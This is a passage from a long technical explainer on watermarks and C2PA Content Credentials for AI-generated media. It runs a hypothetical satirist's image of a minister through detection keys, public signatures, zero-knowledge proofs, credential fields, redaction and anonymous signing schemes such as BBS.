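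The definition also covers only what the watermark adds, because it compares a model's marked output with the same model's unmarked output. A reader who recognises the model's style can tell that the text is AI-generated without the watermark. A private mark would therefore not keep a columnist's use of AI secret from someone with one of the better style detectors that Desai and colleagues tested.

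A mark this weak cannot certify that a single item is AI-generated. An exam board could use it to estimate how common AI essays are, but it would not show whether the minister's supposed press release was AI-generated.

### Detection keys that work only on some topics

A provider that wants to certify single items can instead restrict what each detector can check. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* proposes this approach to prevent the profiling of people's public posts described earlier. The provider labels each output with attributes, such as its subject, and issues detection keys that work only for certain labels. A conference could give each area chair a key for papers in that chair's field. Anyone without a suitable key can't tell marked text from unmarked text.

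The model first writes a draft, and a classifier labels it. The software uses the label and a master key to calculate a secret value, which steers the random choices in the text that the user receives. The detector runs the same classifier on a text, and with a given key it can recalculate the secret value only for the labels that key covers. Because the software derives every secret value from the one master key, the provider doesn't have to make a separate key for every combination of labels. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, that would take 2⁵⁰ keys, about a million billion.

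The prototype used a small Llama model and five subjects: medicine, economics, art, software and sports. Checks with the key for the right subject found the mark in 86% to 98% of texts, while checks with keys for other subjects found one in 14% to 33%. The paper attributes these errors to false alarms in the prototype's error-correcting code, not to leaks between subjects. But a test with that many false alarms is too unreliable to use against a named author. Generating 400 tokens took 10.5 seconds with the watermark and 5.6 without, and each check took about 4.6 seconds.

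Topic labels also may not match what people want to keep private. In the paper's example, a compliance team should check only a company's published reports, but with an unrestricted key it could also check employees' internal documents and legal drafts. The classifier takes only the text as input, so a key for financial topics would work equally well on a published report and a confidential memo. The design also doesn't stop key holders from misusing a key within its permitted topics. Someone with the medical key could scan a person's posts for AI-written medical questions, which may be the posts that person most wants to keep private. The provider holds the master key and can check everything.

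### Sending a document to the provider

When fewer parties hold the detection keys, it is harder to check a text without disclosing it to one of them. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records but may be unwilling to show it to the company that runs the detector. A journalist with a leaked memo has the same problem, and a check would also tell the company that somebody has the memo and doubts it. Laws can limit what the company may keep, but it still receives the document.

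Fairoze and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. A court deciding whether a provider's model wrote a harmful text should not have to rely on that provider's own test. If the provider published its watermark key, anyone could run the test, but with most current watermarks, anyone could also use the key to put the mark on human writing.

### A signature hidden in the text

Fairoze and colleagues solve this with a digital signature. The model first writes a short passage as usual. The software hashes the passage and signs the hash with the provider's private key, producing a signature of about 330 bits. The model then continues in chunks of 16 or 32 characters, each of which must hash to the next one or two bits of the signature. The software redraws any chunk that doesn't match. When the model has too little choice for any chunk to fit, an error-correcting code allows a few wrong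 bits.

A reader needs only the text and the provider's public key to check for a mark. The reader's own computer recovers the signature from the chunks and verifies it against the opening passage. The provider learns nothing about the check, and the only secret is the signing key. Detection took about a hundredth of a second, compared with between 10 and 10,000 seconds for the secret-key watermark that Fairoze and colleagues used for comparison.

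A false positive would require forging a signature, which is not feasible. Someone could still paste a marked passage into their own writing, so a positive result shows only that the text contains a passage the provider's system wrote.

The signature fits only in long texts. It took up about 1,000 tokens in the most compact version and about 2,000 in another, so a 200-word press release is far too short to hold one. The mark is also fragile, because one complete passage and its signature must survive unchanged. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to remove.

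A public test also makes the first leak worse. It keeps the checker's document private, but it lets anyone scan everything a named person has published. A data broker could then build the profile that topic-limited keys are meant to prevent, without the provider's help. The minister's office already has the satirist's public posts, so a free, unlimited detector would be more useful to it than one that leaves the provider a record of each request.

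### Signatures that survive small changes

An ordinary signature fails if a single letter changes. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, replace it with one that still verifies when the text is close to what the provider signed. Their method relies mainly on a property-preserving hash, a short summary of a text that lets software tell whether another text differs from the original in only a few places. The provider signs this summary instead of an exact hash. The language model writes in blocks and hides each block's signature in the next one.

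In the public version, the reader again needs only the text and a public key, while the provider keeps the signing key secret. Lin and colleagues prove that nobody without the signing key can produce a text that passes the test unless most of it is close to something the model wrote. The guarantee does not cover the last block, because no later block carries its signature. The paper contains no experiments, so it gives no speeds or minimum lengths.

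"Close" here means the two texts match position by position except for a few substitutions. Adding one word near the start shifts everything after it, so the blocks no longer line up. The public version tolerates a smaller share of changes than the version with a secret detection key. Lin and colleagues expect better components could extend the method to insertions and deletions.

One version of the scheme also lets the checker reconstruct the AI's original wording from the edited text and the hidden summary, which creates a new privacy problem. Lin and colleagues suggest that a teacher could use this to see how a student changed an AI draft before deciding whether the student broke the rules. But writers also edit drafts to remove information. Suppose an employee has a chatbot write a complaint that names a colleague, then replaces the name with an invented one of the same length before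 publishing it. If the public version with recovery had marked the draft, any reader might be able to restore the real name.

### Proving a result without revealing the key

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A provider can use one to prove the result of a secret watermark test. Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026) describes zkWM, which does this for red-green text watermarks. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its secret word lists without disclosing them. For each text, the provider then proves that the words it counted appear there, that each word is on the list the provider says it is on, that the share of green words exceeds the threshold, and that no words were left out.

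The verifier receives the text, the proofs and the commitment, but not the word lists or the settings that control the watermark's strength. Making and checking the proofs took a total of 305 to 455 milliseconds on a desktop computer for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. According to Nethermind, a provider can also prove that a text does not carry its mark. If so, a court could rely on the provider's own test, because the provider could not falsify the result.

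But zkWM does not protect the person who asks. Only the provider can make the proof, and it needs the text to do so, so the patient would still have to give the provider the medical summary. A provider could avoid this by attaching a proof to every text it generates, but the proof would have to accompany the text and would be valid only for that exact wording.

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) uses this second arrangement for images. Ko and Kim tested it on a type of image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. PP-Mark sets part of the starting noise to a pattern derived from the provider's secret key, the prompt, the random seed, the model and the image size. The provider issues the image with a zero-knowledge proof that the pattern came from a valid key.

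The verifier receives the image, some metadata and the proof, and doesn't need to contact the provider. The software runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then scores how well that noise matches the expected pattern. This check took 0.72 seconds. Of 100 images, 94 still passed after heavy JPEG compression and 87 after cropping to 75% of the picture. A full check also verifies the proof, which Ko and Kim estimate takes another four seconds. The proof is tied to the exact pixels, so any change makes the full check fail. Ko and Kim project that issuing a proof would take 17 seconds per image. The proof is 2.81 megabytes, which may be larger than the picture. Both checks require the metadata to stay with the image.

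PP-Mark keeps the provider's key secret but publishes two values that could affect the satirist. One is derived from the secret key and differs for almost every generation, so it works like the receipt number described earlier, which only the provider can look up. The other is a hash of the prompt, seed, model and image size, which anyone can recalculate without the secret key. If the minister's office guessed the satirist's exact prompt, it could confirm the guess by trying every possible seed until the hash matched. With 32-bit seeds, a good graphics card could try all four billion or so in seconds. Ko and Kim do not discuss this attack, but they warn that stronger provenance tools may make media easier to trace where people need anonymity.

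### Why image marks are rarely both public and robust

With a public image detector, a forger can adjust a picture slightly, see whether the score rises, and repeat until the picture passes. Ko and Kim tested this with full access to each detector and changes too small to notice. The detectors for the six watermarks they compared with PP-Mark accepted every forged image, and five of the detectors did so after fewer than ten adjustments on average. With PP-Mark, 76% of forged images passed the score test, but the full check rejected them all.

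Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that an image mark could, in theory, be publicly checkable, hard to forge and able to survive ordinary processing. Signed metadata has the first two properties but is easy to lose. Existing watermarks survive processing, but their owners must keep the detectors private. In the proposed scheme, the provider would use a model to summarise the image as a list of numbers that stays nearly the same after cropping or compression, sign the list, and hide both list and signature in an ordinary watermark. Anyone could then verify the signature and check that the image still matches the list.

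The proof assumes that nobody can make two different pictures produce similar lists, and the study found that current models don't meet this requirement. On unaltered images, one of the best models scored 0.986 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255, the score fell to 0.057, so the model was nearly always wrong. An attacker could therefore move a genuine signature onto a different picture. In 2021, researchers similarly fooled the image-matching model Apple had placed on users' devices. More accurate models resisted the attacks somewhat better, and Fairoze and colleagues see this as a reason for hope. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, also concludes that the design is infeasible with current machine learning.

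Limited space is a smaller obstacle. A compact signature takes at least 384 bits at standard security, nearly three times SynthID-O's payload, and the list of numbers needs more space. The watermark could instead hold a reference to a database that stores both. But every check would then send a request to the database's operator, who could again see which images people were checking.

Lin and colleagues argue that their property-preserving hashes avoid the weakness of learned summaries because nobody can feasibly find inputs that fool them. But they acknowledge that the available versions are not practical for images. These versions compare pictures pixel by pixel, so they would treat a cropped copy of the minister's picture as a different image. To check that copy without telling the provider, a journalist would have to rely on a test that forgers can fool, such as PP-Mark's score.

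## What does a signed file disclose about its maker?

A Content Credential uses an ordinary digital signature, so it avoids the trade-off between public checking and forgery that image watermarks face. It can also hold far more data than a watermark, which is the source of its privacy problem. The SynthID-O watermark holds 17 bytes. C2PA (2026), the standards body, advises software to set aside 25 kilobytes for the signature and its certificates alone in version 2.3 of its specification. The rest of the record can include prompts, thumbnails and the complete credentials of earlier files.

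### The credential on the minister's image

The standard is now at version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Version 2.3 defines the basic fields, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how services should label AI-generated media. If the satirist's image service follows both, its credential might look like this abridged example, in which the company and values are fictional.

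```
Manifest urn:c2pa:3f0c8a52-7d1e-4b96-a2c4-5e8f10b7d963

Assertions
  c2pa.actions.v2
    action:               c2pa.created
    when:                 2026-11-12T21:47:08Z
    softwareAgent:        ExampleImage 4.1
    digitalSourceType:    trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  c2pa.ai-disclosure
    modelType:            diffusion
    modelName:            ExampleImage 4.1
  c2pa.hash.boxes
    hash:                 9c41…e07b

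Claim
  instanceID:             b81d…44f2
  claim_generator_info:   ExampleImage Web, Linux
  created_assertions:     a hash of each assertion above

Signature
  certificate:            Example Image Services Ltd
  time-stamp:             2026-11-12T21:47:09Z
```

An assertion is one labelled statement about the file. The first of the three here certifies that the image is AI-generated. It records that software created the image from nothing, when it did so and with which tool. The code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", from a news-industry vocabulary, means that a trained model made the whole picture without existing media as its main input. (In a real credential, the code is a web address ending in that word.) Other codes cover a photograph that AI has altered, a composite with at least one AI-made element, and edits by a person. C2PA requires the time, the tool and the code for a newly generated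 AI image.

The second assertion describes the model. It must state only the model's type, but a service can add the model's name and how much a human supervised the work. The third assertion binds the record to the file with a hash of the whole file except the space that holds the credential.

The claim lists a hash of each assertion, so nobody can alter one unnoticed. It also identifies the software that assembled the record and may include the software's version and operating system. C2PA separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those that the software gathered, such as text typed by a user. If the satirist typed a false name into a caption field, the service would not be vouching for it.

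The service then signs the claim and attaches its certificate. Checking software reports the credential as "valid" if it is intact, and as "trusted" if the certificate also comes from an authority on a trust list. A separate time-stamping authority, which never sees the picture, signs a hash of the signature together with the current time. Without a time-stamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

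Finally, the manifest has an identifier that contains a random number and differs for every output, similar to the one Microsoft puts in Paint's images. None of these fields contains the satirist's name.

### A company's certificate or a camera's

The certificate names Example Image Services Ltd because the company ran the model, wrote the record and signed it. The company can use the same certificate for every customer, in which case the certificate, like a watermark with a single key, does not identify which customer generated the file.

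Under version 1.0 of the C2PA specification, from December 2021, a signer could be a person, a pseudonym, someone completely anonymous, a service or a device. Version 2.0, from January 2024, dropped the fields for identified humans, introduced a trust list for certificates that authorities issue to hardware and software, and required the tool that writes the claim to be the signer.

But a tool can belong to one person. C2PA gives the example of a camera that signs each photograph as the user takes it. If the manufacturer gives every camera its own certificate, all the photographs from one camera carry the same public key, so anyone can match them even if the certificate contains no name. One photograph published under the photographer's name, or a warranty registration, is then enough to link them all to the camera's owner.

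The manufacturer could put the same key in thousands of cameras, but a thief who extracted it from one could sign as any of them, and the manufacturer would have to revoke the certificate for all. Some cryptographic signatures hide the signer within a group without requiring a shared signing key.

An editing program on a personal computer may sign with its developer's certificate or with one that the user installs. C2PA lets readers add their own trust lists, including lists for email-signing certificates, which usually contain an email address. It also lets checking software keep a private "address book" of signers the reader has chosen to trust. These options suit a photographer who wants credit. But if the satirist signed with such a certificate, it would identify them directly to every reader, even those whose software did not trust it.

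### Times and serial numbers

Even when the company signs the file, fields such as the creation time can shrink the group of possible makers. If a service's customers make ten million images a day, they make about 116 in an average second. At 100,000 images a day, they make about one. An employer's network team or an internet provider may also be able to see who was connected to the service at the recorded second, and that list will be much shorter than the customer list.

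Rounding the creation time would not hide it, because the time-stamp on the signature gives nearly the same moment. C2PA recommends the time-stamp but does not require it, so the service could omit it, but the credential would then expire.

Someone who collects fifty images posted under the pseudonym can also use the times recorded in the files to learn at what hours the satirist makes pictures, and from that estimate a time zone. Posting times reveal similar information, but the satirist can disguise them by scheduling posts.

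The manifest's random identifier works like the receipt number described earlier, but it can also link pictures that no longer look alike. When the satirist opens the image in another program that supports the standard, C2PA advises that program to copy the old manifest into the new file. The cropped version in the school newsletter could therefore contain the same identifier as the full version under the pseudonym.

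Any source file that the satirist reuses can create the same link. Some source files have no credential but have an identifier in XMP, an older metadata format. C2PA tells programs to use that identifier to refer to the file. If the satirist placed the same logo in a newsletter illustration and in the minister's picture, the credentials of both images could contain the logo's identifier.

A service can also add its own fields, and C2PA gives an asset number as an example. A field could also hold a customer number. Outsiders are more likely to notice a customer number there than in a watermark's payload, because anyone can read a credential. Two researchers with one account each could generate a few images and look for a value that stays the same within each account but differs between the two. They would miss an account number that the service encrypted differently for every image.

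### Starting from a photograph

The file reveals more about the satirist if the picture starts from their own photograph. Suppose they took a picture at a rally with a camera that supports the standard, then asked the image service to add the sleeping minister. The service's record would then begin with "opened" instead of "created" and point to the photograph as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for a source file.

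When a satirist has an AI service edit a photograph of a rally, C2PA advises the service to keep the photograph's own credential in the new file. C2PA's example of a camera credential contains the GPS position, details of the camera and a thumbnail of the picture. The finished satire might then disclose where its maker stood on the day of the rally. If the satirist had the service remove a friend from the crowd, the thumbnail of the original could still show the friend.

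The record may also describe the removal. C2PA recommends that programs record which part of a picture AI has changed. In its example, the record contains the coordinates of a rectangle and a note that the program removed a tree from the background. Readers could learn from a similar note on the rally photograph that a person had been standing there.

These details show why Chandramouli and colleagues separate fully synthetic content with no user input from AI-assisted edits. Without user input, the service has only its own actions to record, but a file submitted for editing already contains information about a person, which the service may pass on under its own signature.

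Few pictures fit the first category exactly, since most begin with a prompt. C2PA allows a credential to include what it calls the generation recipe, which is the full prompt, the random seed, the settings and any reference images. It warns that prompts may contain personal information, and tells services to get the author's consent before including them. The style of a long prompt could also identify its writer, as a caption's could.

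Using several programs adds clues, even if each program signs with its developer's certificate. Suppose one customer in 50 owns the same camera model as the satirist, one in 20 uses the same version of an editing program and one in four uses the same operating system. If these choices are independent, the combination fits one customer in 4,000, which reduces ten million possible makers to 2,500. In the entropy measure used earlier, the file's history removes about 12 of the original 23.3 bits of uncertainty about who the satirist is.

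Chandramouli and colleagues propose treating labelling as a privacy engineering problem. Their controls include collecting less data, disclosing only selected parts of it, and limiting who can see the records and for how long. The abstract of their talk gives no results on how well these controls work.

The standard leaves some room for such controls. C2PA describes a program that removes part of a file's history and keeps only a code for the source, such as "AI-generated". The rally photograph's location and thumbnail would then disappear from the new file, but readers would have to trust the program that removed them. Under the same document, however, a service should keep the link to any credential that a reference image has.

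### Checks that go online

A reader's software can verify the signature and the file's hash offline, but it may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate. C2PA advises the signing program to get the certificate's status from the authority before signing and attach it to the file, a practice known as stapling. If the status is missing or too old, the reader's software may request it from the authority. The request identifies the certificate, so the authority learns that someone at a particular internet address is examining a file signed with it.

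Asking the certificate authority whether the image service's certificate has been revoked reveals little, because that certificate could belong with any of the company's pictures. If a certificate is unique to one camera, the authority could learn where people are opening that photographer's work. Downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would hide which one the reader was checking, but C2PA forbids signing programs to use such lists because they can be large.

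Some files carry only the web address of a credential stored on a server. The server's operator sees every check, as the operator of a watermark's database would. C2PA recommends an encrypted connection for such external data but also permits an unencrypted one, which would let others on the network see what the reader fetched.

### Adding a name on purpose

Many photographers and artists want their names on their work. C2PA lets other groups define assertions, including ones about who created the content, and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has defined one for identity. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft of the group's specification, the ordinary C2PA signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware. The optional identity assertion lets the holder of a digital credential prove control of it and state their role in making the file. The group has since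 released version 1.2, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

Proving control of a credential does not prove that the name in it is correct. How reliable the name is depends on who issued the credential and what they checked. The issuer might be a certificate authority, a newspaper that vouches for its staff or a government identity service. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report by the public-interest research group World Privacy Forum, discusses connections to both commercial and government identity systems. An issuer could check a person's passport and let them publish under a pen name, but it would know who was using that name.

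An identity assertion also makes profiling easy. A collector who searches for one person's credential can gather every file that carries it, along with the creation times, AI tools and source pictures recorded in each. If the satirist uses an editing program that adds their identity to the school newsletter's illustrations, their name would also appear on the minister's picture if they forgot to switch that feature off. Using a separate credential for each kind of work would stop the public from linking the two, but an issuer that had issued both credentials could still do so.

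World Privacy Forum reports that some users of the standard want creators' identities to stay attached to their work at all times, while others do not want to be identified. An optional identity assertion works for both groups only as long as publishers, platforms and employers do not require it.

### How much control the satirist has

The World Privacy Forum is more broadly concerned that products can override the privacy choices in the standard. Cameras and media software may automatically add precise locations and details about creators. The Forum also cites C2PA's own study of possible harms, according to which people could lose control of their personal information and states could misuse the system to suppress speech.

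C2PA has answers to much of this. It describes adoption as opt-in and "strongly" encourages companies to let creators and publishers control whether the record includes certain data. It has also moved to certificates for hardware and software, so a person who uses an AI service doesn't need a certificate.

The weakness of this advice is that companies can ignore most of it. C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper that the specifications define how Content Credentials work but not how companies put them into practice. "Opt-in" may also describe the company's choice, not the user's. In a rollout that began in August 2026, Adobe's applications automatically attach C2PA metadata to AI-generated and AI-edited content, a change Adobe attributes to new regulations in *Generative AI content transparency* (2026).

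C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025, which adds some outside scrutiny. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. C2PA says the programme checks for correct implementation, security and interoperability, and does not mention limits on how much a product records about its users. The World Privacy Forum finished its research around the time the programme opened and did not review it.

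### What redaction can remove

If the satirist deletes a field from a finished credential, the hashes no longer match. The C2PA standard instead allows redaction, in which a later program deletes an assertion from the older manifest or overwrites it with zeros, then signs a new manifest that records the removal. Some parts of a credential cannot be redacted.

| Information in the older manifest | Can a later program redact it under version 2.3? |
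|---|---|
| Location and camera details in a metadata assertion | Yes |
| Thumbnails | Yes |
| Stored prompts and reference images | Yes |
| Identity assertion | Yes |
| Times of creation and editing, tools used, descriptions of edits | No, because the actions assertion must stay |
| Hash that binds the manifest to the file | No |
| Signing certificate and time-stamp | No |
| Manifest identifier and file title | No |

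The rule on actions has awkward results. A program may delete the thumbnail that shows the satirist's friend at the rally, but it must keep a note that someone removed a person from the picture. C2PA protects the actions assertion because readers need it to understand a file's history, and for AI-generated images it also certifies AI origin. The standard lets programs remove only whole assertions, so a program cannot keep the AI code and erase only the exact time.

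A program can go further and redact the link to a source file. C2PA then requires the program to delete the source's whole manifest if nothing else refers to that manifest. This would remove the camera's certificate and the rally's location, but the image service's own record would still show that the image was made from an existing file.

Redaction adds a new manifest, which records another tool, another signature and usually another time. It also lists the label of what the program removed, so a reader may see that the file once carried an identity assertion or location data. The label is there so that readers can judge whether the removal was acceptable, but a hostile reader can also use it to learn what to look for in older copies. The World Privacy Forum quotes an acknowledgment in C2PA's harms study that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

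In one such case, the old claim still contains a hash of the deleted assertion, because removing the hash would break the signature. The hash allows the same guessing attack as PP-Mark's hash of the prompt. If the assertion held only coordinates to four decimal places, and the reader knew that the photograph came from a city 20 kilometres across, a laptop could try the few million possible positions in seconds.

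C2PA lets a program add a salt, 16 or 32 random bytes, to the data it hashes, so that guessing the coordinates alone is not enough to reproduce the hash. The salt is optional, and it works only if the program that redacts the assertion also deletes the salt.

### Removing the whole credential

C2PA warns that a credential can also be lost entirely when someone takes a screenshot or exports the file through software that drops metadata. The satirist might remove it deliberately, or a social network might without the satirist asking.

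A file stripped of its credential is no longer certified at all. Checking software reports that it found no credential, which may mean that someone removed one or that the file never had one. C2PA advises people to treat files with missing credentials cautiously, and the World Privacy Forum notes that a missing credential can count against a file's trustworthiness. Without a credential, readers may take the satirical picture of the minister for a photograph. If someone strips the credential from a genuine photograph to hide where they took it, readers may suspect that the picture is fake.

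A platform could read the credential before deleting it and show its own "AI-generated" label. That would hide the time, the identifier and the source pictures from the public. But readers would have to trust the platform, and anyone who downloaded the picture would have no signature to check.

Stripping the credential removes everything a stranger could read in that copy of the file, but leaves the provider's generation record and any watermark in the pixels. C2PA also promotes what it calls durable Content Credentials, in which a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture can be used to find a copy of the credential in a searchable database. A fingerprint requires nothing hidden in the file, so the satirist has nothing to remove.

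A screenshot could then lead a stranger to the complete credential, including the creation time and the rally photograph. If the company stored its copy before the satirist redacted the location, the search could return the location too. How well stripping the credential protects the satirist would therefore depend on who is allowed to search the database and what it returns. The code and the company's signature are enough to certify AI origin, but the signature covers the entire claim. The company would have to sign a shorter record for the public to release only those two items.

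## Can a signature prove origin without naming the signer?

An image service that signs with a company certificate already hides the satirist among its customers. The signature can identify the satirist when their own equipment does the signing. Suppose the satirist leaves the service and runs an image model on a laptop, using a program that must sign its own output. If the developer has arranged a separate certificate for every installed copy, the next picture of the minister contains a key that belongs to that laptop. Phones that sign AI-edited photographs raise the same problem, and so do people who sign AI work themselves.

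C2PA signatures rely on X.509 certificates, which Christian Paquin, a cryptography specialist at Microsoft Research, calls "inescapably linkable" in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (March 2026) because an authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) notes that the holder of an X.509 certificate reveals all of it, including a unique serial number used to check for revocation. A signer could put a more private credential in an identity assertion, but the claim would still carry an X.509 signature.

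Paquin's examples come mostly from journalism and whistleblowing. In one, a photographer who documents human rights abuses wants to show a connection to a news agency. The agency would rather not know which photographer took the picture, so that nobody can force it to identify them. Paquin compares four strategies for such cases.

| Strategy | Can readers link two files from one signer? | Can the issuer recognise the signer's certificate? | Does the current C2PA specification allow it? |
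|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | Only the original signature |

### A certificate the signer makes

Anyone can generate a key pair and use it to sign their own certificate under a pen name. Readers then see the same public key on all the signer's files, but they have to get the certificate from somewhere they trust, such as the signer's website. Paquin thinks this suits a Banksy-style artist who wants people to recognise the work without learning who made it.

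If a satirist signs a picture with a key that doesn't name them, the signature does little to prove that the picture is AI-generated. No authority has checked what software the satirist runs, so a record that labels the picture AI-generated is only the satirist's word. The key also links everything the satirist signs with it, including anything published under their real name.

### A new certificate for every picture

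If each file has its own key and certificate, readers can't link files by matching either one. Google does this on the Pixel 10, its first phone line to attach Content Credentials to every picture from the camera app. Google's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the process.

The phone's Titan M2 security chip generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside. The phone sends the public key to Google's certificate authority with an attestation, a statement signed by the phone's hardware. The authority can use the attestation to check whether the phone is genuine, whether it runs a certified version of Android, how recently it received security updates, whether a registered app made the request and whether the chip created the key. The authority then certifies the public key, and the phone uses the private key to sign only one picture.

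Google decided against the usual approach of asking users to log in before requesting a certificate, because it would create a record linking people to their certificates. Its certificate authority also has a policy of not logging information, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a user. Lynch and Hanna conclude that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to link a user's images to the user or to one another.

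Paquin cites the Pixel as an example of one-use certificates but says they don't stop the issuer from tracing them. The two accounts differ over what counts as protection. Outsiders who compare keys will find no match, regardless of Google's policy. But Google's certificate authority receives every public key it certifies, and only its policy prevents it from recording which phone or address sent the request. A government that can compel Google could order it to start keeping such records.

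Small details can also let outsiders link a user's pictures. A phone that signs offline may need to collect certificates in advance. If it collected twenty at once and all became valid at the same second, a reader could group the pictures by that time. The phone also signs its own time-stamps, because it may have no connection when the user takes a picture, and a permanent time-stamping key would link the pictures again. Lynch and Hanna write that no two images ever share a public key, which prevents this if it also applies to time-stamps.

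The Pixel is also a personal device that signs AI output. Google Photos attaches credentials to any JPEG that a user edits with AI tools. Slides by Bray (2025) for a conference on photo metadata show that the credentials identify the device only as "Pixel camera" and that the feature is not optional.

One-use certificates need a lot of infrastructure. A million phones each taking ten photographs a day would use ten million certificates daily. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reports that the designers of a digital identity system rejected single-use credentials for now because of the complexity and overhead. Online revocation checks also reveal more, because each check of a one-use certificate concerns exactly one picture.

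### One signature on a list of attributes

BBS signatures remove the issuer's ability to recognise the signer. They are named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, and slides from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, list their 2004 paper on short group signatures first in the method's history. In IETF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), a draft internet standard, the issuer signs a list of attributes with one signature of constant size, and the holder can later prove that the signature exists while disclosing only some of the attributes.

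Suppose the developer of the satirist's program issues a credential to each registered copy. It contains four attributes: the group G ("registered copy of ExampleImage Desktop, 2026"), a licence number, a country and the date of purchase. The software turns each attribute into a number. The signature consists of a number *s*, which the issuer picks at random for this credential, and a point *A* on an elliptic curve:

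A = 1/(x + s) · (P + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + m₃H₃ + m₄H₄)

Here *m*₁ to *m*₄ are the four attributes, *P* and *H*₁ to *H*₄ are fixed public points, and *x* is the issuer's secret key. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, which is easy but believed to be infeasible to undo. The fraction 1/(*x* + *s*) is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *x* + *s* in the curve's arithmetic, so only someone who knows *x* can calculate it. The issuer publishes a key *W* = *xQ*, where *Q* is another fixed point.

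The satirist's program never publishes *A* or *s*, because either would work like a serial number. For each picture it picks a new random number *t* and calculates two points, writing *B* for the expression in brackets above:

A′ = tA  and  B′ = tB − sA′

If the signature is genuine, *B*′ equals *xA*′. A reader can test this without knowing *x* by using a pairing, a function *ê* that takes two points and lets software compare the numbers by which someone has multiplied them. The test is

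ê(A′, W) = ê(B′, Q).

This shows that *A*′ and *B*′ have the right relationship to the issuer's key, but not that they belong to a member of group G. The program therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values of *t*, *s*, *m*₂, *m*₃ and *m*₄ that produce *B*′ when *m*₁ is G. It chooses a random mask for each secret, calculates a point from the masks, and hashes that point together with *A*′, *B*′, G and the hash of the picture to get a number *c*. For each secret, it then publishes the mask plus *c* times the secret, or a similar combination. Readers can check these values against the public points, but the masks hide the secrets.

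Because *c* depends on the picture's hash, nobody can move the proof to another picture. Anyone who checks the proof learns only that a member of group G with a credential from this issuer made it for this file. The issuer learns no more than that, even by comparing the picture with its complete list of signatures, because for any member's *A*, some value of *t* would give the same *A*′.

A BBS signature takes 80 bytes on BLS12-381, the usual curve for the scheme. A proof in the standard's current format contains three points of 48 bytes and four numbers of 32 bytes, plus 32 bytes for each hidden attribute. The satirist hides three attributes, so the proof takes 368 bytes, a small fraction of the 25 kilobytes C2PA sets aside for a signature and its certificates.

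The choice of attributes can still make a holder traceable. The mathematician Greg Bernstein told the W3C Credentials Community Group (2024), which works on standards for digital credentials, that the cryptographic part of BBS is unlinkable, but that values unique to a holder can be used for tracking. If a platform insisted on seeing the licence number, all the satirist's pictures could be linked. *BBS+ signatures*, by alinush, explains that an issuer can even sign attributes it never sees, because the holder can submit them in sealed form.

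C2PA does not accept BBS signatures. Paquin suggests either a version of X.509 that supports them or permission for other kinds of credential to sign a manifest. Adopting BBS would change more than file formats, because C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases every decision to trust a file on the signer's identity. Readers would instead have to trust a group and whoever admits its members. Paquin's BBS prototype is a small demonstration in which a made-up issuer signs a toy credential and the holder binds it to the hash of a C2PA file.

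### Hiding an ordinary certificate

Paquin's other prototype keeps ordinary certificates. The device signs the file in the normal way, and software then replaces the identifying parts of the record with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof establishes that there is a certificate *C* and a signature *S* such that:

- *S* is a valid signature on this record, which contains the file's hash, under the public key in *C*
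- a trusted authority signed *C*
- *C* was valid when the software made the proof

The file's record and the authority's public key are public. The signature stays hidden, as does the certificate, including its serial number, validity dates and the signer's public key. Hiding only the certificate would not be enough, because with ECDSA, the most common kind of elliptic-curve signature, anyone who has a signature and the signed data can narrow the signer's public key down to a few candidates.

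This proof requires the signed file but not the signer's private key, so someone else can make it. In one of Paquin's scenarios, a confidential source sends a signed video to a newspaper, which wants to publish it in a form that can still be authenticated. The newspaper could replace the source's certificate with a proof before publication, but anyone who seized or stole the newspaper's original would find the certificate inside. The satirist, using a BBS credential, could not leave the proof to a publisher, because making it requires the holder's secrets.

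The original signature complies fully with C2PA, but the anonymised file does not, because it uses a non-standard signature algorithm and a custom assertion that current checking software cannot process.

*zk-X509* (2026) describes a way to register on a blockchain with an existing certificate without revealing it. The user's software proves that the chain of signatures leads to a trusted root authority, that every certificate in the chain is in date, that the user holds the private key and that the certificate is not on the authority's revocation list. It also produces a "nullifier", an identifier that is always the same for a given certificate, so that nobody can register twice. Putting such an identifier on pictures would be a mistake, because it would work as an account number.

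### How large and how slow

Paquin publishes no proof sizes or times for either prototype. On an earlier page, Paquin judged from early prototyping that proofs over certificates were practical, but said the details needed more experiments.

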